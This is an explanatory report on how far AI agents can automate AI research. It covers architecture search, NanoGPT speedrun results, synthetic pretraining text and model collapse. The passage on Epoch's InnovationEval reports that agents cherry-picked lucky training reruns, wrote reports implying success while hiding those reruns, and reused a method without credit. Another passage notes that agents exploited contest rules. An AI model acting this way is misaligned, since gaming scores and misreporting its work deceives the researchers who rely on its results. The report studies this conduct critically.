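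Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated Narang and colleagues' exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings for all, and trained the standard design three times to see how much scores vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only two changes were clearly better than the standard design, and training with one of these broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

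Seven changes that beat the standard design at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat it again. Two clear failures stayed behind at the larger size. But the order of the seven changed, and the leader at 1.2 billion fell to sixth. Small trials may therefore be better at showing whether a change helps than at picking the best one, at least when the larger model is only two and a half times the size. One of the seven was the squared function from Primer, another automated search. Its lead was 0.5 points at the smaller size, which could be chance, and 0.9 points at the larger.

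Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor filter. When they replaced the function that weighs tokens in attention with a different one, loss rose by 2.4 percent but the average benchmark score fell by 16 points. Lourie and colleagues assume the opposite, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, and this held in their comparison of normalization layers. That assumption seems less safe for changes to attention, which are what ASI-Arch was searching for.

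### What recent open-weight models adopted

Two ideas that failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests change residual connections, through which each layer of a standard Transformer adds its output to a running signal. Hyper-connections split that signal into several streams and mix them at each layer, while attention residuals vary how much each layer takes from each earlier one. At 1.2 billion parameters, hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2 points and attention residuals by 6. Yet two leading open-weight models of 2026 use versions of these ideas.

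*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains part of the conflict. DeepSeek also found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers with ordinary hyper-connections. If each layer amplified the signal by 5 percent, for example, ten layers would amplify it 1.6 times and 60 layers almost 19 times, so a shallow test model might not reveal the problem. DeepSeek therefore allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such matrices cannot amplify the signal, even when many are applied in sequence.

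Model size is a less convincing explanation for why attention residuals failed in Zhao and colleagues' test. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports gains from a variant at sizes from 220 million to about 8 billion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a small but consistent benefit in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for about 4 percent more training cost. Zhao and colleagues tested one version with settings fixed in advance, and either the version or the settings could have caused the failure. An automated search could also reject a good idea because its first implementation was poor.

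Other changes in these models were first tested on ladders. A mixture of experts replaces a large feed-forward layer with many smaller "expert" networks and sends each token to only a few of them, which adds parameters with little extra computation per token. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes its version to "empirical scaling law analysis". According to the commentary *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the team found that more experts lowered the loss at a fixed compute budget, so it used 384 per layer where DeepSeek-V3 had 256. Kimi K3 has 896 and activates 16 for each token.

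K3 also uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Moonshot first tested this design, Kimi Delta Attention, in a model with 48 billion parameters. According to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), it compared several ratios of linear to full-attention layers at the same compute budget and found that three to one worked best, with one to one close behind. K3 kept roughly the three-to-one ratio at 2.8 trillion parameters, but other parts had to change. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes extra normalization to stop signals from exploding and a new way to spread tokens evenly across experts, because the usual method adjusts too crudely when there are nearly a thousand experts.

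The length of the texts used in an experiment also matters. By the same article's estimate, K3's mixture of layers needs more memory than full attention in every layer for texts under about 2,900 tokens, but much less for long ones. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is too short to show this benefit. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, which compresses earlier tokens and uses only a selection of them. With a million tokens of text, its larger version needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens.

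Many of these ideas can be traced to published research. Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet, which descends from the design ASI-Arch started with. DeepSeek's residual connections modify a proposal from 2024, and the company revised them again in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The labs also copy one another. In November 2026, as Raschka notes, Moonshot replaced K3's full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, and another recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combines attention designs from both companies with DeepSeek's residual connections.

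DeepSeek presents V4's attention mechanism as its own team's work, and neither the introduction nor the conclusion of its report mentions an automated search. "To minimize risk", the team kept many components that had passed preliminary tests, which made the design complicated. The team also says it does not fully understand why two of its fixes for unstable training work.

Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, reports in its K3 launch post that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization (rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips). This made the design run faster, but Kimi does not credit K3 with the design itself. Kimi also claims about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than K2, but that figure includes better data and training methods, so the architecture's share is unknown.

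The post does not say how many designs the team rejected or whether a model suggested any of them. An agent could have proposed a variant, or run the comparison used to choose between two, without being credited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders usually cannot tell what changed from one model to the next, let alone who or what proposed it.

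## Can AI systems find better training methods on their own?

Besides the architecture, a lab has to choose the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters), the size of each adjustment, the data mixture and the post-training method. A better choice of any of these can save compute or produce a more capable model. Labs rarely disclose whether a person or an AI agent proposed a change, so the clearest evidence on whether agents can find such improvements comes from public contests and tests.

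The simplest setup is autoresearch, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its loss on unseen text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it undoes it and tries something else. METR (2026) cites speed-ups that autoresearch found in nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chatbot, as one sign that agents can contribute to AI R&D. But the value of such a success is hard to judge without knowing what people would have achieved with the same time and money.

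### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, allows that comparison because people have competed in it for years. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Every entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same held-out web text using eight H100 GPUs. Each contributor tries to speed up the code behind the current record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

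METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by the depth of its idea. Shallow changes needed little more than a new software version or a different setting. Moderate changes, such as increasing the batch size in three phases, needed some expertise. Deep changes were novel or applied an idea from another field in a non-obvious way. METR reserved "breakthrough" for new research that others later adopted widely. Its example is Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun and that Moonshot later used in Kimi K2. METR also noted whether contributors had imported an idea unchanged, adapted it or invented it.

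Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times and invented ideas another 1.6 times, and these speed-ups multiply. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper changes added a further factor of only about 1.5. An agent with no original ideas could therefore, in principle, have achieved most of the speed-up. But much of the early progress consisted of catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

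Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were specialized research systems, and they mostly made the code run more efficiently or adjusted the training schedule. One of them, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. But recent records set by people look much the same, so four examples cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

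METR gives four reasons to be cautious about treating the contest as evidence about AI R&D. An agent may appear to discover an improvement that it is recalling from its training data. The records include only successes, and nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts the four agents made. As in architecture search, what helps a small model may not help a frontier model. Finally, pretraining is only one part of AI R&D, and it is unclear how a speed-up there would combine with progress on the other parts, a problem METR calls composability.

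Agents' recall of training data was a problem in practice. When METR later started agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, one model, Opus 4.7, wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then did so. A project called OpenRSI is preparing larger tests, including one in which agents would work on progressively larger models, from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, using more than 18,000 GPU-hours per run.

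### What an agent's improvements cost

METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only on budgets smaller than this. Its costs include running the model and the GPU time for its experiments.

The measure depends on agents running out of ideas sooner than people do. An agent may find several easy improvements for a few hundred dollars, but running it again mostly turns up the same ones. People start more slowly but keep finding new improvements. If agents no longer ran out first, the two cost curves would not cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR notes that this would count as automation by many definitions if it happened across all of frontier AI R&D.

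METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the speedrun's most active contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1 percent speedup. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. An agent that has spent $3,300 therefore matches human progress per dollar if it has made training about 1.3 percent faster.

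Six models then worked on record 78, each with up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a total improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

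These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve 1 percent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The two best models stay well ahead of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 whatever the estimate, because those two gained nothing. METR's set-up also encouraged waste. Each agent had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most bills. But METR expects cheaper experiments to change the horizons little, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

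The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and judged about 70 percent of them fit to use. He rejected tricks that exploited the rules, such as ending training the moment the loss reached the target. He liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the model had developed after finding delays in the logs of its training runs. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by recombining a few settings.

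### Newer models and better experiments

The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Later models did much better in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a set of 153 runs published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026. The runs used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and rewards better optimizers. Eighteen models worked without internet access, some for more than a week. They started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 only 8 percent.

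Each result is the best of several attempts by that model. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so models ranked next to each other could easily swap places. The difference of about 500 steps between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large for this variation to explain, although GPT-5.5's best run was much shorter.

Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones tested them better. Weaker models dropped an idea after one poor run, or after a failure caused by their own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with different random seeds and retried failed ideas when the rest of the training recipe had changed. Fable 5 eventually tried pairs of changes that improved training together, although each change made it worse alone. Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture-search agent could not find such combinations because of its keep-or-discard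 rule.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning technique resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models or the contest were responsible for the lack of new methods. There is also little sign yet of faster progress in the wider field. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, but public discoveries of optimizations had not. Labs may be making discoveries that they keep private.

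### Other goals with a clear score

Agents have also done well at post-training when someone else has defined the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a small model. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), all measurable with existing benchmarks. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and checks the scores before trying again.

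The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which shows that the agents had done more than fit their methods to the test. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. Eight hours is a short time for research, and METR's work on the speedrun suggests that people gain on agents as budgets grow, but the agents were still solving a useful problem.

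A good result could come from skilful programming or from well-chosen experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by having the model under test only describe experiments, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

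The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how soon a model reached it, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that a good researcher would also reach.

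Having a clear score seems to matter a great deal. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a variant in which the models could not see how their work would be scored, and the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The variant is still relevant to frontier labs, where researchers often work under similar conditions because they have to devise their own measures of progress.

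Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a language model classify 540 of the final submissions. None contained a component absent from the literature, but none of the human submissions did either. About 72 percent of those combined known components, 20 percent tuned an existing recipe and 8 percent modified a component. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so this result is weak evidence about whether models are less inventive than people.

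### Matching a method that people invented

InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, focuses on invention and allows far more compute. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs, to develop a new post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. Any new technique with a gain similar to SDPO's would have counted.

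SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model may get only a single score for a long attempt and no indication of where it went wrong. If a model writes a program that crashes, the training software shows it the error message and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each token of that program. Tokens in the faulty line usually become less likely. The software then adjusts the model so that its predictions without the error message move closer to those it makes with the message.

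Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure was 15 percent after comparing methods at similar running times and excluding the part of the gain that did not come from the method. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

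Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention its own. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

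Owen and Bye could find this out only by checking the work themselves, which takes some of the labour an agent is meant to save. The speedrun has rules against the same trick. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs, with seeds the agent could not change, beat the target by a set margin. It had added such rules after earlier models exploited their absence. The agents' success in such contests is therefore partly due to people who made the score hard to cheat.

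Epoch also tested whether knowing about SDPO in advance would help. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the test was under way, and both showed signs of having learned the details of SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several experiments failed. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the full text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so the models had difficulty implementing the method as well as coming up with it.

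Epoch tested agents on a single technique, SDPO, which it chose because it had worked. Most human attempts to improve post-training probably don't produce anything as good, and if ten research teams had each used 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem, several might well have failed too. The 15 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how far agents are from human researchers in general. The false claims and the failures by models that knew the method are more informative, because a competent researcher with the paper in hand should be able to reproduce its main result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI R&D, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test. Each new version will need a newer paper, since models learn about the old ones.

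### Judging which ideas are worth trying

Agents are good at improving a quantity they can measure, but much less reliable at inventing a method. They also seem to find it hard to judge ideas in advance. An agent tuning a training script can tell from the loss within a few minutes that a guess was wrong, but it can't check a research proposal this way until somebody has done the work.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of this skill. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict each new score. A naive forecast repeats the last score. Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Models have closed about half the gap between the naive forecast's error and this unavoidable error. If the trend continues, they will close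 90 percent of it around October 2030.

*TasteVal* measures how well models predict scores, but not how well they decide which problems are worth working on. Another benchmark, *TASTE* (2026), by Baig and colleagues, tests judgement before any results are known. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it judges models against experts' preferences rather than the results of the research, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

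METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was less certain about whether the model could fully automate AI R&D, but thought this unlikely.

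## How do models write pretraining text, and when does it make the next model worse?

Pretraining needs text, and people write good text far more slowly than labs add chips. Labs therefore have their existing models rewrite or compose text to train the next model. A well-known objection is that models trained on the output of other models get worse.

### The supply of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 400 trillion tokens of usable public human text and argues that this stock cannot sustain the growth of training sets beyond this decade. Most recent models still train on less than a tenth of that amount. Kimi K2, for example, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

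Good text is much scarcer. The chip maker Nvidia removed duplicates from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 4.4 trillion tokens of English. It placed only about 550 billion of those tokens in the highest of five quality levels (Su, Kong and colleagues, *Nemotron-CC*, 2024). A training run of 15 trillion tokens on those alone would repeat each page about 27 times.

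Repeating training text helps for a while, but Su and colleagues cite an earlier finding that returns diminish after about four passes. On each pass the model predicts more of the text correctly, so it has less to learn, and eventually it memorizes the wording instead of learning anything that carries over to other text. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, measured the effect of a single repetition in *BeyondWeb* (2025). A model with one billion parameters averaged 46.2 percent on 14 benchmarks when it read 20 billion different tokens, and 45.5 percent when it read 10 billion tokens twice.

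### Passages written from seeds

Microsoft popularized an early method with Phi, a family of small models trained partly on textbook-style passages written by larger ones. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. A program picks keywords at random from web pages to vary the topics, then puts them into a prompt for a textbook chapter or tutorial with definitions, examples and sometimes exercises. A 7-billion-parameter model writes chapters of about 450 tokens each, and simple rules filter the results.

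Phi models were trained partly on textbook-style chapters written by another model. *BeyondWeb* reports that Phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times their size. But the content of such chapters comes from what the generator learned in its own training, so its errors and gaps pass into the new training text. A generator with enough knowledge to write good chapters is also expensive to run.

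DatologyAI compared Cosmopedia, an open collection of such passages, with summaries that a smaller model wrote of web pages. Models trained partly on Cosmopedia averaged 47.1 percent and those trained partly on the summaries 46.7 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for repeated web text. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from packing information more densely, which doesn't require a model that knows the subject.

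### Rewriting web pages

Many developers now produce pretraining text by having models rewrite existing web pages. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They cut pages into pieces of at most 300 tokens, because paraphrases of longer pieces often lost information, and had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase each piece in one of four styles: simple language for toddlers, Wikipedia-style prose, terse and difficult prose, or questions with answers. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that the models would also learn to handle typos and messy formatting.

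An invented example shows two of these styles:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | Home > Tips > Kitchen. KETTLE HACK!! that white crusty stuff is limescale (calcium carbonate), u get it from hard water. harmless but ur kettle boils slower. half vinegar half water, leave 1 hr, rinse. 14 comments |
| Wikipedia style | Limescale is a deposit of calcium carbonate that hard water leaves in kettles. It is harmless but slows boiling. Soaking the kettle for an hour in equal parts vinegar and water, then rinsing it, removes the deposit. |
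| Questions and answers | What is the white deposit in a kettle? Limescale, which is calcium carbonate from hard water. What removes it? An hour's soak in equal parts vinegar and water, followed by a rinse. |

The rewrites leave out the menu and the spelling mistakes but keep the facts. Maini and colleagues stress that rewriting can speed up learning but cannot supply new knowledge.

Su and colleagues use three small models to grade every page, then choose the prompt according to the page's quality. For poor pages, a 12-billion-parameter model writes a Wikipedia-style version to remove noise and errors. Good pages don't need this repair, so the model rewrites them to produce more text in different words, including question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts. A program then deletes incomplete outputs, outputs under 50 tokens and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased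 version". This process produced 1.9 trillion tokens, about four-fifths of them from good pages.

Moonshot rewrote some sources more than once for Kimi K2. Its software splits a long document into chunks, rewrites them in order while preserving the surrounding context, and joins the results. The prompts vary the style and perspective, and a separate check compares the meaning of each passage with its source. *Kimi K2* reports testing an early version of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 percent correctly after ten passes over the original Wikipedia text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten different rewrites.

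All three versions took ten passes, so they needed roughly the same amount of training, but the figures exclude the compute used to write the text. The first rewrite accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain, which may be one reason Moonshot rewrote each of its other large collections at most twice.

### How much training it saves

Three of these teams estimated how much less training a model needs to reach the same result when part of its text is synthetic:

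| Study | Largest model | Compared with | Reduction in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | C4, a noisy web collection | About 3 times |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | Unfiltered Common Crawl | 5 to 10 times |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection | 7.7 times |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | The best rewritten text in Nemotron-CC | 2.7 times |

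None of these figures counts the compute spent on writing the text.

Kang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens each and measured their loss on human text from 15 other sources. The speedup of 5 to 10 times applies to a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text, and only when the total amount of text is large. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on textbook-style passages alone was clearly worse. Mixtures with one-third textbook-style passages beat web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

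The web text in that comparison was unfiltered. Labs normally filter theirs, and filtering alone might have achieved part of the saving. The fitted curves also suggest that rewritten text helps larger models less.

*BeyondWeb* has a similar problem, because DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality. The factor of 7.7 therefore combines the effects of selection and rewriting. The factor of 2.7 compares two ways of rewriting good pages and does not measure the gain over good human text. A smaller test in the same report separates these effects better. A model trained on good pages and rewrites of them averaged 49.2 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for a model trained on the good pages twice. The gain of 3.7 points must come from the rewriting, but DatologyAI is reporting on its own product.

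*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) is the most careful comparison of recipes so far. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM, a strong collection of filtered web text, scored 13.8. Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored slightly lower, at 13.1, but rewriting pages as mathematical word problems raised the score to 15.3. Using a better generator to rewrite pages as tables with a question raised it to 17.2. Scores varied by less than half a point between random seeds, so chance cannot explain the larger gains. The team did not calculate how many training tokens these gains would save.

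Scores rose most on reading comprehension and factual questions but fell on two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that text full of questions and answers may partly train a model for the format of the tests.

Kang and colleagues found that about 30 percent rewritten text worked best, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent. The studies may disagree because they used different measures. A model lowers its loss on human text by learning how people write, including their slang and digressions, while benchmarks mostly test facts and reasoning in a tidy form. The right share therefore depends on what the lab wants to improve.

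Developers in 2026 have made different choices about how much synthetic text to use in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open family of models with almost 22 terabytes of published pretraining text. About three-quarters of it consists of worked solutions, rewrites, dialogues, planning exercises and similar material. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic training set generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

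Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no synthetic text to pretrain the model in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The team used 30 trillion tokens of human text and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. It wanted capabilities to be "learned, not inherited", because it believes that models trained to imitate others are harder to steer. The model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks, so a strong model doesn't require synthetic pretraining text.

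Rewriting may matter more where good text is especially scarce. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-language model, describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of lower-quality German text into 73 billion. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on German text that was better to begin with.

### Do stronger models write better training text?

Su and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which better data produces better models, which then write better data. This would be a clear case of recursive self-improvement if each new model wrote noticeably better training text than the last.

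So far, stronger generators have added little. Kang and colleagues found that text from a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better, and in one style it did worse. DatologyAI saw only marginal gains beyond 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was usually enough. Even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters, increasing the generator from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters added only 0.2 points. A somewhat larger generator did help with a more complicated prompt that asked it to plan before rewriting.

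In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, models trained on SmolLM2's varied, error-prone text did better than those trained on Qwen 3's more accurate but uniform text. SmolLM2 was the most useful generator tested, yet it got only 57 percent of its equations right, and 23 percent of its supposed word problems contained no numbers. In one sample, it turned an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams into a question about who he was. Qwen 3 followed instructions much better and got 79 percent of its equations right, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. However, the tests used small models and short training runs, and false arithmetic might do more harm to a frontier model.

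A lab therefore gains little by using its newest model to rewrite existing text. A stronger generator may matter more for text written from seeds, because the generator supplies the facts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company SKT used stronger open models alongside its own to write new synthetic text, but it does not isolate the effect of the stronger models. A stronger generator also helps more when it must solve problems instead of rephrasing pages, as when labs generate tasks and solutions for later training.

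### How repeated copying loses information

Model collapse is the loss of information that can occur when each model learns from the previous model's output. The mechanism can be illustrated with a bell curve instead of a language model.

Suppose the heights of adults in a city follow a bell curve, described by its mean and its variance, which measures how widely heights spread around the mean. A researcher measures 100 adults and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those measurements most probable. The researcher then draws 100 simulated heights from the fitted curve, discards the real measurements, fits a new curve to the simulated heights and repeats the process.

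The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from their own mean. Any sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fit slightly underestimates the spread. With *n* samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*). With 100 samples the factor is 0.99, so after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original variance remains on average. A few runs with unusually high variance pull up that average, and the median is about 13 percent. As the variance shrinks, very tall and very short people disappear from the samples first. The mean also drifts, since no real measurement corrects it.

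With 10,000 samples, 99 percent of the variance would remain after 100 generations. Language models learn from trillions of tokens, so they should probably lose very little overall, but they can still lose rare facts, which may occur only a few times in all that text. If a fact would appear three times on average in a generated collection, there is about a 5 percent chance that it will not appear at all, in which case later models cannot learn it from that collection.

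Developers also narrow the output on purpose. When Su and colleagues generated their text, they excluded the least likely words at each step, which together made up a tenth of the probability, and favoured the likeliest of the rest. This makes the text more reliable but removes variety, which generating more text doesn't restore. In the height example, discarding everyone more than two standard deviations from the mean removes fewer than 5 percent of the people but cuts the variance by 23 percent in a single generation.

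In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated collapse in a language model. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate replacement text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the damage was minor.

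### What changes when labs keep the original text

A lab has no reason to throw away its human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) therefore tests what happens when each generation of models adds synthetic data to all the earlier data. In the paper's experiments and in a simple mathematical model, the error kept growing when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed bounded when the data accumulated.

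Accumulating data limits the error because each new set is a smaller share of the pool. Suppose the first fit has a squared error of 1 and each generation produces as much data as the original set. If each new set replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, so the tenth fit has a squared error of 10. If the sets accumulate, the second makes up only half of the pool, so its random error shifts the fit by half as much and adds 1/4 to the squared error. The third adds 1/9, the fourth 1/16 and so on. The total approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, and never exceeds it. Dey and Donoho (2024) extend this limit to a wider class of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

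The error remains bounded even as real data makes up an ever smaller share of the accumulated pool. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, larger quantities of purely synthetic data slow the growth of the error but do not stop it.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a harsher conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also study a simple mathematical model, but in theirs a fixed share of the training examples is synthetic and systematically wrong. Adding more data with the same mixture then lowers the error only to a certain floor. This floor rises with the square of the synthetic share, so it is a hundred times higher with 10 percent synthetic data than with 1 percent. It also depends on how wrong the synthetic data is, and disappears if that data is perfect.

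The two results are compatible because the two groups define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues also apply it to an error that stops falling. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a position paper, traces much of the wider dispute to such differences in definition and in assumptions about how much real data remains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. Runaway collapse is therefore unlikely for a lab that keeps its human text, and the more realistic risk is that its models' error stops falling.

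Kang and colleagues looked for signs of that floor in actual pretraining and found none with rewritten text. Their fitted curves put the lowest achievable loss below that of web text alone for nearly every mixture that included synthetic text. Textbook-style passages did raise the loss, much as the theory predicts. The difference may be because a rewrite takes its content from a page that a person wrote, so the page's rare facts have a good chance of surviving. However, the experiment covered only one generation, and the estimates of the lowest achievable loss are extrapolations.

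Filtering is another defence. Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting the better outputs with a verifier could prevent the decline, even when the verifier was imperfect. Moonshot compares each rewrite with its source for a similar purpose. Although a filter can remove errors, it cannot restore what the generator left out, and a filter that prefers typical text makes the data even less varied.

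In pretraining experiments so far, models trained only on rewritten text have learned the facts but become worse at predicting ordinary human writing. Maini and colleagues found higher perplexity on many kinds of human text, probably because the rewrites contained few of its special characters and irregular styles. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, and replacing half of the tutorials with web text raised the score to 14.3.

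### What the text costs to write

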